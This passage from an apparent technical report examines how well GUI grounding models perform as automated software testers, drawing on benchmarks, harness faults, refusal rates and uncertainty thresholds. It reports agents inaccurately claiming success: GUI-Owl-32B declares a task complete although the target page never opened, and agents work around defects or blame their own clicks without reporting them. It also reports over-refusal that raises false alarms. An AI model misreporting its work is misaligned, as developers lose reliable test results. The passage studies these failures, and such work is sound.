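| Windows | 87.8% | 67.7% |
| macOS | 87.0% | 68.8% |
| Linux | 75.4% | 61.2% |

The wording of the instruction affects scores about as much as the platform does. On Windows, scores were 20 points lower with advanced instructions than with basic ones, a larger gap than the one between Windows and Android with basic instructions.

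On the professional software in ScreenSpot-Pro, GTA1-7B hit 78% of the targets in office programs, compared with 50% to 56% in each of the other groups, which cover computer-aided design (CAD), programming, creative work, science and operating systems. The share of its predictions that landed on a wrong element ranged from 18% in office software to 45% in CAD.

Icons appear to be harder than text, although the evidence here is old. Wizwand's *GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot-Pro CAD*, a page that collects published results, lists five methods, the latest from December 2025. All five did better on text than on icons, and the best hit 33.0% of text targets but 7.8% of icons. *ScreenSpot-Pro* counts about three-quarters of the targets as text in both the office and the CAD groups, so a shortage of icons cannot explain why office software is easy.

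Evidence on target size and screen resolution is indirect because none of these results compares small and large targets in the same software. Enlarging parts of the image with ReClick raised *ConClick*'s score by 6.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro's high-resolution screens, but by only 1.0 on MMBench-GUI L2 and 1.6 on OSWorld-G. This is consistent with small targets causing many of the errors on ScreenSpot-Pro, though ReClick also gives the model another chance to choose between candidate widgets.

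### Finding a widget and understanding it

A model can click the right control and still fail to operate it. If a test says to set the volume to 70%, a click anywhere on the slider hits the right widget, but only one part of the slider gives the right volume. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,209 examples of this kind from desktop, web and phone screenshots, covering 23 types of control. Annotators drew one box around the whole control and another around the part that produces the required state. The model gives one point to locate the control and a second point to operate it.

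The eight models Ji and colleagues tested found the control much more often than its working part. The best, UGround-7B, reached the exact state in 32.8% of the web examples and 22.8% on average across platforms. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 14.9 points when GPT-4o suggested a box for the second click, so much of the problem was still location. These models are old, and each had a single attempt on a still image. A tester working in a live application could see that a slider had stopped at the wrong value and move it again.

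Models can also make mistakes about widgets they don't have to locate. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) marked the relevant widget on the screenshot before asking about it, so the model did not have to find it. The benchmark has 3,483 questions on 292 applications. The columns below show how often models answered correctly about what a widget does, what the layout means and what state the interface is in. For the last column, the model was given the screen before and after an action, along with the type of action, and had to pick the action's details, such as which of several nearby points someone had clicked.

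| Model | Function | Layout | State | Details of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.1% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 87.1% | 81.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 84.1% | 88.4% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.6% | 74.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8% | 60.0% | 53.2% | 39.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 59.5% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 34.3% |

Eleven of the twelve models in the full comparison did worse on state than on function. In one example, a "What's New" panel lay over a page of icons in Safari, and three leading models incorrectly identified the panel as blocking the icons. A tester that made this mistake could report working icons as unusable even if it had located them all correctly.

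The last column is the most relevant to wrong-widget errors. A tester that clicks "Save as template" by mistake has to recognize from the new screen that it pressed the wrong button. No model in the comparison reached 50% on questions of this type. All of the models date from 2025, and grounding scores have risen considerably since then, so current models may well do better.

Training a model to operate interfaces can even weaken its understanding of them. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B but does worse on questions about what widgets do. Shi and colleagues suspect that training for task completion made it worse at following the question format. If so, part of the drop in its score doesn't reflect lost knowledge.

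They also turned 39 of the questions into tasks and gave them to five models. No model completed a task after getting the matching question wrong, so they conclude that knowledge is necessary for success. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because failure was likely anyway. Even after a correct answer, the models completed between 0% and 20% of the tasks, and two of them completed none.

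### Misses caused by the set-up

Some recorded misses occur because the test harness misinterprets the coordinates a model gives. The released Qwen3-VL-8B answers in pixels under its own computer-use prompt, while the *ConClick* version of the same model uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. Suppose the "Save" button is at (1,440, 810) on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. On the second scale, the correct answer is (750, 750). A harness that reads those numbers as pixels will click 690 pixels too far to the left and log the correct answer as a large miss.

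Resizing creates the same kind of fault. Many systems shrink a large screenshot before the model sees it, and the harness must then convert the answer back:

x on the screen = x in the image × (screen width / image width),

and likewise for y. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, *ConClick* accepts images of up to about 8.8 million pixels. A screenshot of 5,120 by 2,880 pixels exceeds that, and has to shrink to about 77% of its width. If the harness skips the conversion, a click meant for x = 4,000 lands near 3,100. If the model sees only a crop, the harness must also add the crop's position on the screen.

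Shrinking a screenshot removes detail even when the conversion is right, because a 20-pixel icon on that screen reaches the model about 15 pixels wide. Size limits also vary between models. According to Roboflow's *Claude Opus 4.7 vs GPT-5.5*, Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, more than three times the resolution of earlier Claude models. A harness that still shrinks every screenshot to the old limit loses that extra detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives some different advice for Opus 4.7 than for the 4.6 models, so a team should review its settings whenever it changes models.

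Zoom settings that suit dense professional screens can reduce accuracy on other screens. ZoomClick, a method that searches a screenshot by repeatedly enlarging part of it, raised the *ConClick* model's accuracy from 66.0% to 66.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests dense professional screens. The same settings lowered its accuracy from 70.2% to 65.9% on OSWorld-G.

Faults in the software around the model are common in agents generally. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found 158 bugs in 34 agents that work with images or sound, including GUI agents, robots and driving systems. In 21 of them, the agent's plan and choice of tool were right, but the tool did something unexpected. In nine, the agent worked from wrong, incomplete or outdated information about its surroundings. These categories are much broader than coordinate faults,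 but either could make a sound decision look like a wrong click.

Very low published scores deserve the same suspicion. GPT-5.1's 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro may reflect a mismatch between the model and the test set-up as much as a lack of ability, and the score alone does not distinguish between the two.

The pattern of misses helps distinguish a fault in the test harness from a model's confusion between widgets. A scaling fault shifts every click by the same proportion, so the misses grow with distance from the top left corner and affect both large and small buttons. A model that confuses widgets tends to click squarely on particular wrong ones. Before measuring anything else, a team can ask the model to click a few large, clearly labelled buttons in different parts of the screen. If it misses them in a regular pattern, the coordinates are the first thing to check.

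## Testing the model with missing, renamed and restyled widgets

Most grounding benchmarks show the model a screen that contains the target, drawn in one style and described in one way. Software under test offers no such guarantee. A team runs its tests because something has changed, and the change may have removed, moved or renamed the very button that a test step mentions. The right reaction depends on the change:

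| Change to the settings page | What a good tester does at the step "click Save" |
|---|---|
| A developer deletes "Save" by accident | Reports that the button is missing and clicks nothing |
| "Save" moves to the top of the page | Finds it there and clicks it |
| "Save" becomes "Apply" | Clicks it if only the function matters, and reports the new label if the test specifies the old one |
| A new theme turns the button from blue to grey | Clicks it as before |

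High accuracy on ordinary items is weak evidence that a model will refuse instructions for missing widgets. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Holo1.5-72B was the most accurate model on basic grounding, at 85.2%, but it refused none of the 900 instructions for widgets that were not on the screen.

### A button that is no longer there

If an update deletes the "Save" button but leaves "Save as template", a model that always returns coordinates will probably click "Save as template". If the test checks only for a confirmation notice, the tester may accept "Template saved" and pass the test, which hides the regression. A test that also reloads the page would fail, but developers reading its report would look for a storage fault instead of a missing button.

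*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, CVPR 2026) distinguishes two errors that ordinary scores count together. In a confusion, the target is on the screen but the model picks something similar, such as the table tennis icon instead of the tennis icon. In a fabrication, the target is absent but the model gives a location anyway, such as a position for 17 November in a calendar that does not show that date. The click on "Save as template" is a fabrication, even though it lands on a real button.

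Their benchmark, GUI-HalluBench, began with about 5,000 English and Chinese screens from phones, websites and desktops. Three models judged which screens could support a confusing or impossible instruction and suggested one each. For a phone's control centre, they proposed the nonexistent buttons "Dark Mode", "Security Lock" and "Battery Saver". An annotator picked the best suggestion, and three more people had to agree that it was right. The final set has 2,000 items, of which about 40% test confusion and 60% fabrication. The two scores are:

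localisation accuracy = correct locations / confusion items

rejection rate = refusals / fabrication items

On the English half, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Localisation accuracy | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Jedi-7B | 63.3% | 43.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8% | 41.1% |

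The top general-purpose models refused to give a location for missing widgets more often than the models trained for interfaces did, but some were worse at finding widgets that did exist. Even Gemini 2.0 invented a location for more than a quarter of the missing widgets, though all of these models are now old.

The prompt probably lowered the rejection rates, because it told the model to output only coordinates, and refusing meant disobeying that instruction. A model may have noticed that the widget was missing and still given coordinates. The benchmark's overall average should also be read with care, because a model that refused every instruction would score 50%, a higher score than six of the 14 models got.

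Zhang, Jing and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a prompt that makes the model list every element on the screen before it answers, barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's English rejection rate (67.8% to 68.5%) but raised localisation accuracy by three points. The second, fine-tuning on a large mixture of interface data that included 10,000 screens annotated for confusion or fabrication, raised the rejection rate to 74.3% and localisation accuracy to 69.1%. They argue that hallucinations stem from poor parsing (failing to list correctly what is on the screen), citing the fact that models that parse well also hallucinate less. The fine-tuning result doesn't show whether better parsing reduced hallucinations, because the training covered both parsing and refusal.

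### Refusal scores in 2026

OSWorld-G also has a refusal category, which makes up 54 of its 564 items. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to open Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible. The researchers tried to teach their own Jedi models to refuse, using over 2.6 million examples that paired instructions with unrelated screenshots, but the models still rarely refused. These examples may be too easy, since they don't teach a model to notice that one button is missing from an otherwise familiar page.

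The newest comparison comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, a method for training models to act without writing out their reasoning:

| Model | All OSWorld-G items | Refusal items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 66.3% | 44.4% |
| *RISE*, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.1% | 37.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 69.7% | 22.2% |
| GUI-Libra-8B, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6% | 0.0% |
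| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 56.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B correctly refused 29 of the 54 items. After *RISE* training it refused 20, and the GUI-Libra version refused none. Training that always rewards a click seems to teach a model to click even when it should refuse. However, GUI-Owl's refusal score did not change when Liu and colleagues applied *RISE* to it.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 54 items. GUI-Owl refused correctly on 24 of them, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 58%. The test set-up affects the scores even more. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives Qwen3-VL-8B a refusal score of 1.9%, or one item in 54, even though the model's overall score of 57.4% is almost identical to the one in *RISE*. The refusal scores probably differ because of the prompt or what counted as a refusal. A published refusal score is therefore a poor predictor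 of how the same model will behave in another test harness.

A prompt can encourage a model to invent a location. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes how to turn video tutorials into training data, includes a prompt that lets the model mark a target as absent but tells it to prefer a best guess if anything plausible is visible. This suits a first pass that must not overlook targets and is followed by a stricter second pass. In a tester, the same wording would send the click to "Save as template". *LookAgain* (2026) instead gives its model a separate "confirm" tool for declaring that the instruction does not apply.

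Models need a way to report that a task is infeasible, but having one often isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues' prompt told models to return [-1, -1] for infeasible tasks, yet most of the specialised models never did. Their test items are harder than mismatched screenshots because they change one detail of a valid instruction, such as "upper left corner" to "upper right corner". Larger models did not always refuse these more often. Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused 78%, Qwen3-VL-8B 64% and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B only 26%.

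Refusing too often also causes false bug reports. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) uses a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether an instruction is feasible before any click. It caught 68.5% of the infeasible items in OSWorld-G and wrongly refused 3.3% of the feasible ones. At those rates, in a test suite of 1,000 steps where ten targets are missing, the checker would catch about seven missing widgets and raise 33 false alarms. After a refusal, the harness should therefore wait for the page to finish loading, scroll to the parts that were off the screen and check again before the tester reports a missing button.

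A page can also contradict an instruction without a widget being deleted. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) generates test cases in which an element has the wrong attribute, the page is in the wrong state or the content differs from what the instruction assumes. On the settings page, the instruction might be to click a blue "Save" button that is now red, remove the second saved time zone when there is only one, or select a time zone that is no longer in the list.

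### The same page with a new look

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, changed pages in a controlled way to see which changes break a model. They took 390 steps from the saved web pages of Mind2Web and rendered each page in four versions:

- the original
- a restyled version, with new element styles and shuffled buttons
- the page at 70% zoom
- the page with text shrunk by up to a fifth.

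Each version has a direct instruction that names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one that locates it by its neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Reviewers kept a step only if the target and instruction were sound in all four versions. The three models tested are open 7B models from one family, and their scores are averages over runs with and without written reasoning.

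| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

Relational wording on unchanged pages lowered scores by 27 to 56 points, the paper's most striking result. Zooming out lowered them by three to eight points. Smaller text made no significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons, and restyling made a significant difference in only one comparison.

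Restyling changed the outcome of 698 of 4,680 clicks (14.9%), but average accuracy barely changed because 378 clicks went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from the instructions, because the program picks the neighbouring landmark after shuffling the page, so a relational instruction can change with the layout. Direct instructions avoid that problem, and with them restyling still changed 9% to 11% of outcomes. After a redesign, a team using such a model would see some tests start failing and others start passing for reasons unrelated to the software. Running the suite twice on an unchanged page would show how much of this is ordinary randomness.

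Wang, Sikka and colleagues also read through failures and sorted them by type. They give no counts, so the list shows what can happen and not how often:

- **Wrong region of the right widget.** The model means the right button, "Done" in their example, but clicks the wrong part of it.
- **Fabricated location.** The model correctly describes "Notifications" in the left sidebar, then gives coordinates somewhere else. Unlike a GUI-HalluBench fabrication, this happens with a widget that exists.
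- **Wrong spatial relation.** Told to click the link to the left of "Side effects", the model clicks one to the right.
- **Matching text instead of function.** Asked for the "First Name" text box, the model clicks the label above it, which may still work on some forms.

The model's written explanation can be right when its click is wrong, so the explanation is poor evidence that the model clicked correctly. Anyone reviewing a failed test therefore needs to see the click marked on the screenshot.

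On zoomed pages, the models sometimes clicked whatever was now in the target's old position. The researchers take this as a sign that models memorise where things usually are. If so, a moved "Save" button is a particular risk, because the model may click whatever replaced it.

Neither written reasoning nor light fine-tuning was a reliable fix. Written reasoning reduced UI-TARS's drop on relational instructions from 63 to 49 points but made GTA1 worse in every condition. Fine-tuning on up to 25,000 altered pages did not help on average, and the larger training set hurt performance more than the smaller one. More thorough training might work better.

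### The same widget in other words

A test author can call the same button "Save", "the blue button at the bottom" or "the button left of 'Save as template'". In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models click the same place whichever description they are given. They chose 100 Windows screenshots and, in each, one widget that was fairly easy to confuse with others. They had GPT-4.1 describe that widget by its appearance, its neighbours and its section of the screen, then used GPT-4.1 again to remove descriptions that were wrong or spatially imprecise, or that fitted another widget. After a manual review, 1,712 descriptions remained, about 17 per widget.

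One of their measures is the spread of a model's clicks. If c₁ to c_K are its clicks for K descriptions of one widget, c̄ is their average position and d is the diagonal of the widget's box, then

spread = (1/K) Σ |c_k − c̄| / d.

A model that always clicked the same wrong button would have a spread of zero, so this measures consistency and not correctness. The share of clicks outside the box is more useful to a tester. The table gives it for five of the 12 models:

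| Model | All descriptions | Clear instructions, reworded | All descriptions, app in a smaller window |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 38.9% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 4.8% | 73.1% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% | 87.9% |

For the middle column, the researchers took the clearest instructions and added spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases. Models still made few errors. They made many more when the description relied on position. The low error rate with synonyms is mildly encouraging for renamed widgets, since an instruction to click "Save" on a page that now says "Apply" also requires matching synonyms. But the tester may click "Apply" without mentioning the change, so if the label matters, the test has to check it in a separate step.

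The last column gives results for the same screenshots shown as smaller windows on a desktop background. Operator's error rate more than doubled with these, which is a good reason to run the application under test at full size.

These rates describe a model's average sensitivity to wording. Jandial and colleagues also searched for the worst case, using an agent that hunts for a valid description the model gets wrong:

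1. The agent tries several descriptions of a widget and notes which ones the model handles correctly.
2. GPT-4.1 explains why those were easy and plans harder ones, for example by referring to a lookalike nearby.
3. The agent tries the new descriptions and repeats the cycle until it has five failures or has completed ten rounds.
4. GPT-4.1 discards failures caused by a faulty description and keeps the best of the rest.

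The researchers ran the agent on 50 screenshots and two open models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B. Its success rate of up to 84% is the share of failure-causing instructions that people judged to describe the widget correctly. The other instructions were wrong, so those failures can hardly be attributed to the model. The rate does not measure how often the models fail, and it excludes widgets for which the agent found no failure-causing instruction.

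Even a good model will usually lose to such a search. If a model missed 13.5% of descriptions at random, the chance that it would miss at least one of 17 would be

1 − 0.865¹⁷ ≈ 92%.

Real misses cluster on difficult widgets, so the true chance is lower, but a worst-case result is still a poor guide to how often a typical test step will fail. The difficult instructions also don't transfer well to a stronger model. Operator failed on only 12.5% of the instructions that UGround failed on, about the same as its 13.5% failure rate on ordinary descriptions. A team looking for risky wordings in its own tests therefore has to run the search against the model it uses.

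### Knowing when to hold back

A tester that cannot avoid every wrong click could stop and ask for help when its confidence score for a click falls below a threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk as its average loss on those cases. For clicks, selective risk is the error rate among the clicks the tester makes. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

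Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 clicks and 20 are wrong. Sorted by confidence, they might look like this:

| Clicks accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 most confident | 1 | 40% | 2.5% |
| The 60 most confident | 3 | 60% | 5% |
| The 80 most confident | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| All 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

A team that can tolerate one wrong click in 20 would accept 60 clicks and send the other 40 to a person or a stronger model. If the confidence scores were unrelated to accuracy, the error rate would stay near 20% at every threshold.

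The difficulty is getting a useful score, because most grounding models return only a point. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, ask the model for the same click ten times, with some randomness, and measure how far the answers scatter. They group the answers into regions of the screen and combine three measures of disagreement. The one with the most weight is

U = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is region i's share of the total score. If "Save" has a share of 0.9 and "Save as template" 0.1, U is 0.18. If they have 0.5 each, it is 0.5.

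The method then sets the threshold using a sample of clicks with known answers. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted clicks, then chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the team's limit. With 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted new clicks of the same kind will also be below that limit.

Wang, Fan and Wang tested a combined uncertainty score on six open models using ScreenSpot-Pro. When a random wrong click was compared with a random right one, the score was higher for the wrong click between 63% of the time (GTA1-7B) and 82% of the time (GUI-Actor-2VL-7B). Guessing would give 50%. The combined score also did better than a score based on the model's own token probabilities for all four models where the two could be compared.

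Rejecting uncertain clicks was not enough to meet strict error limits. The lowest limit in the main results was 34%, and GTA1-7B could not meet any of the listed limits below 46%. Some wrong clicks looked as certain as the right ones, so no threshold could separate them. Passing Holo1.5-7B's uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, worked better. With the 34% limit, the two models together scored 58.7%, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5-7B alone and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. Current models have a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages, so they may be able to meet stricter limits there.

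Repeated sampling can miss errors that a model makes consistently. A model that wrongly picks "Save as template" ten times out of ten looks certain, and such consistent mistakes are plausible because different models often pick the same distractor. ScreenSpot-Pro has no missing targets, so these results don't show whether the answers scatter when the right button is gone. The threshold is valid only for clicks like those in the calibration sample, and a redesign can make new clicks unlike them. A team that relies on a threshold should recalibrate it after major interface changes and include some deleted widgets in the sample.

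## How a wrong click becomes a false bug report or hides a real bug

If a tester clicks "Save as template" instead of "Save", the result can look the same as if "Save" had failed to store the setting. A tester that attributes its misclick to the application sends developers a false bug report. It can also miss a real bug by mistaking a broken "Save" button for its own misclick.

### Where the click landed and what the verdict says

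The table below assumes that a broken "Save" button shows its notice but does not store the time zone.

| | Tester clicks "Save" | Tester clicks "Save as template" |
|---|---|---|
| **"Save" works** | **Pass:** correct. **Fail:** false alarm, perhaps because the page was still loading | **Pass:** correct, but the tester never tried "Save". **Fail:** false alarm, because the old time zone returns |
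| **"Save" is broken** | **Pass:** missed bug, perhaps because the tester set the time zone another way. **Fail:** bug caught | **Pass:** missed bug, because the tester accepted "Template saved". **Fail:** correct, but for the wrong reason |

Both verdicts are possible in every cell, so you can't tell from the verdict alone whether the click was right. Two of the four correct verdicts come from tests in which the tester never clicked "Save". If the tester rightly fails the test but describes what "Save as template" did, developers will look in the wrong code, and the test will keep failing even after they fix the real bug. If the tester rightly passes the test after the same misclick, the test may keep passing after an update breaks "Save". Ordinary accuracy counts both verdicts as successes, so "Measuring pass and fail verdicts on scripted tests" uses a stricter measure.

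Sometimes the harness causes the error. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 26.3% of the failures it studied to the tools that observe the screen and locate targets. One desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, gave its model a screen size of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels regardless of the real size. Such a fault has the same effect on a bug report as a misclick by the model.

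### Working around a bug, or taking the blame for it

Gao and colleagues name two ways a tester can reach a real defect and still not report it. The tester may work around the defect to finish the task (goal-oriented masking) or assume that its own click went wrong (execution-bias attribution).

The main example is a task list whose "Clear Completed" command leaves the completed tasks on the screen. UI-TARS-72B and GUI-Owl-32B both detected that the command had not had the expected effect, but neither reported a bug. UI-TARS-72B's explanation was that the command might need further confirmation, and it tried another way to remove the tasks. GUI-Owl-32B gave two possible explanations: it had misidentified the element or clicked the wrong point.

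Other runs ended with a false claim of success. In the car diagnostics app AndrOBD, a menu entry called "Bitcoin" did not respond. GUI-Owl-32B tried it twice, then reported the task as complete, although the page it was supposed to check had never opened.

Newer models can make similar mistakes even when their task is to find bugs. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to find and fix problems in web applications. In the project tool Focalboard, when one user shared a board with another, it did not appear in the second user's sidebar. Four agents reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognised the bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended because the existing automated tests did not expect the sidebar to change.

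When a click gets no response, a tester can often reasonably guess that it clicked in the wrong place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 clicks land on empty background by mistake and two land on buttons that a defect has disabled, so twelve get no response. A tester that treats all twelve as its own mistakes is right about ten but misses both bugs. If it reports all twelve as bugs instead, it catches both but raises ten false alarms. To do better, it has to check where each click landed.

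### GUITestBench

Gao and colleagues built GUITestBench to measure how often agents report the defects they encounter. They took 26 real defects in 12 Android apps from public GitHub issues and wrote 143 navigation tasks that lead through these defects without mentioning them. In an app that stores loyalty cards, for example, the "Navigate Up" button returns the user to the home page instead of the search results. One task lists the steps that trigger this defect. In another, the agent is only told to find which of the "Phone" cards has a certain type of barcode, so it has to open several cards and encounters the defect on the way back.

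The benchmark calculates recall over all 143 tasks and precision over only the tasks in which the agent reported a defect. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either one is low, so an agent cannot score well by reporting everything or only the most obvious bug.

| Tester | Recall, one run | F1, one run | Recall, three runs | F1, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
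| UI-TARS-72B alone | 9.68% | 15.03% | 17.95% | 19.55% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 16.73% | 22.95% | 26.95% | 33.35% |
| GUITester with UI-TARS-72B | 26.60% | 29.50% | 43.40% | 43.70% |
| GUITester with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 28.10% | 32.18% | 47.90% | 48.90% |

The best unaided agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had an F1 of 22.95% in one run. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 37%, so in nearly two-thirds of the tasks where it reported a bug, none of its reports was correct.

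For the three-run figures, a defect counts as found if at least one of three attempts finds it. This shows what repeated testing could catch at best, and it says little about how dependable a single run is. If the misses were random, an agent with a recall of 16.73% would find

1 − (1 − 0.1673)³ ≈ 42%

of the defects over three runs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B found 27%, so its runs tended to miss the same ones. A team that runs the tester three times must also sort through the false reports from all three runs.

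The prompt may have encouraged some of the masking. It included instructions to watch for defects and a list of five warning signs, but also an instruction not to interrupt the main task on finding one. The benchmark is also small, because many of its 143 tasks share a defect. Since every task leads through a defect, the results don't show how often these agents would raise false alarms in a working app. The agents are now old, and results for newer ones are in "Measuring bug reports from open-ended exploration".

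### GUITester

The last two rows of the table show GUITester, a system that Gao and colleagues designed to prevent both failures. It uses separate agents to navigate, detect problems and explain them.

1. **The planner** splits the task into small steps and adds "test intents", which are extra checks along the way. It may try a second route to the same page, enter an empty string or special characters in a search box, or confirm that a button opens what it should.
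2. **The executor** carries out each step. This is an ordinary GUI agent such as UI-TARS.
3. **The monitor** compares the screen with the expected result after each action. It can mark the step as done, let the executor continue, or declare a failure. It does not decide who caused the failure. Declaring one ends the step, so the executor cannot quietly work around the problem.
4. **The reflector** looks back over the recent actions, with each click marked on its screenshot, and blames either the agent or the application. If the agent slipped, the executor can try again, up to a limit. If the application is at fault, the reflector records a defect and the planner looks for another route.

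On the settings page, a mark between the two buttons would suggest a misclick, while a mark in the middle of an unresponsive "Save" button would suggest a defect. In one session with the sports app ESPN, the reflector attributed one problem to the agent, whose click outside a pop-up closed it, and another to the application, whose "Learn More" button did nothing.

GUITester reached an F1 of 48.90% over three runs, compared with 33.35% for the same executor working alone. In a single run, its implied precision was about 38%, almost the same as the unaided agent's 37%, so its reports were about as reliable and the improvement came from catching more bugs. Because GUITester also adds two other models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-Plus, the comparison does not show how much the division of labour contributed. Chen and colleagues later found that separate verifiers improved detection for every agent they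 tested, which supports the general approach.

The system did best on defects that appear right after a single action. With UI-TARS-72B as the executor, recall rose from 13.5% to 48.3% on these defects and from 9.3% to 17.9% on defects that need a sequence of actions to appear. These figures don't average to the overall recall in the paper, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact sizes.

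Marked clicks are less useful when the model has confused two widgets. If it clicks "Save as template" by mistake, the mark sits on "Save as template", and a reflector that confuses the same two widgets will miss the error. In the shopping app Harbor Freight, GUITester reported that clicking one BRAUN lamp in the product list opened the page of a different BRAUN lamp. Gao and colleagues present this as a real defect, but a click on the wrong lamp would have had the same result.

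The monitor can also check for the wrong thing. In ESPN, it reported a defect because a video page had no article text, though the page wasn't meant to have any.

### Slow pages that look broken

A tester can raise a false alarm without misclicking if it judges a page before the page has loaded. GUITester waited three seconds after each action. In the property app Zillow, it clicked a link to an article, saw no article, and tried again. When the article again failed to load in time, GUITester reported the link as broken. The second attempt added little evidence because the same slow connection affected both.

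Such delays can be common on cheap phones. Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaitLens*, studied testing agents at Meituan, a Chinese company whose services include food delivery and hotel booking. In a sample of 468 clicks on four low-end devices with slow connections, the median time until the screen was ready was 6.97 seconds. They then took 3,868 interactions from the company's daily tests and calculated how often a fixed wait would have been too short:

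| Wait after each action | Screenshots taken too early |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 71.79% |
| 2 seconds | 23.60% |
| 3 seconds | 13.16% |
| 5 seconds | 8.04% |
| 10 seconds | 2.25% |
| 20 seconds | 0.13% |

Meituan waits 20 seconds, which nearly eliminates early screenshots but is slow. In the smaller sample, waiting took up 42.3% of the time, mostly after the screen was ready. Ikeura and colleagues trained a small model to detect when the screen was ready. It cut the average wait to 2.2 seconds, but 15.64% of the screenshots were taken too early, slightly more than with a fixed wait of three seconds. In one case, a shop's name had appeared but its list of offers had not, which a tester could report as missing content. In another, a voucher's price changed after the model had classified the page as ready, which a tester could report as a wrong price.

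The study used recordings, so it does not show how many early screenshots would have led to false bug reports. A sensible compromise is a short wait for ordinary steps and a long one before any failing verdict. The harness should keep the screenshots from the whole wait, because the "Settings saved" notice may appear and disappear before the wait ends. Even with these measures, a tester can still act on a half-loaded page and press the wrong thing.

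### Small error rates in long tests

If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 20-step test has a 46% chance of at least one error if the error rate is 3% per step, and about a 10% chance if the rate is 0.5%. The open 7–8B models discussed earlier miss 4% to 7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-v2, so a 3% rate is not especially pessimistic.

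In the earlier example, 20 of the suite's 1,000 tests should fail. If each test has 20 steps and the tester makes an error on 0.5% of steps, about 93 of the 980 tests of working software would contain at least one error. If all of these ended in a failing verdict, even a tester that caught all 20 bugs would have a precision of only 18%. At an error rate of 3% per step, there would be about 447 false alarms, and precision would drop to 4%.

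The chance of an early screenshot grows with the number of steps in the same way. With a three-second wait and Meituan's rate of 13.16%, the formula gives a 94% chance of at least one early screenshot in 20 steps. The chance falls to about 3% with a 20-second wait.

Real errors are not independent, because some widgets are much harder to identify than others. A model may confuse "Save" with "Save as template" in every run and make no mistakes in an easier test. At a 3% error rate per step, the 1,000 tests would contain about 600 errors. If each affected test contained four of them, 150 tests (15%) would be affected, compared with 46% if errors were independent.

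One error also makes others more likely. After a wrong click, the next target may not be on the screen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that misread their own history, add text to an already corrupted search, or keep toggling a control. On a settings page, toggling could leave a checkbox in the wrong state even if the tester clicked the correct widget each time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a similar pattern in a coding agent. 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain part of that gap.

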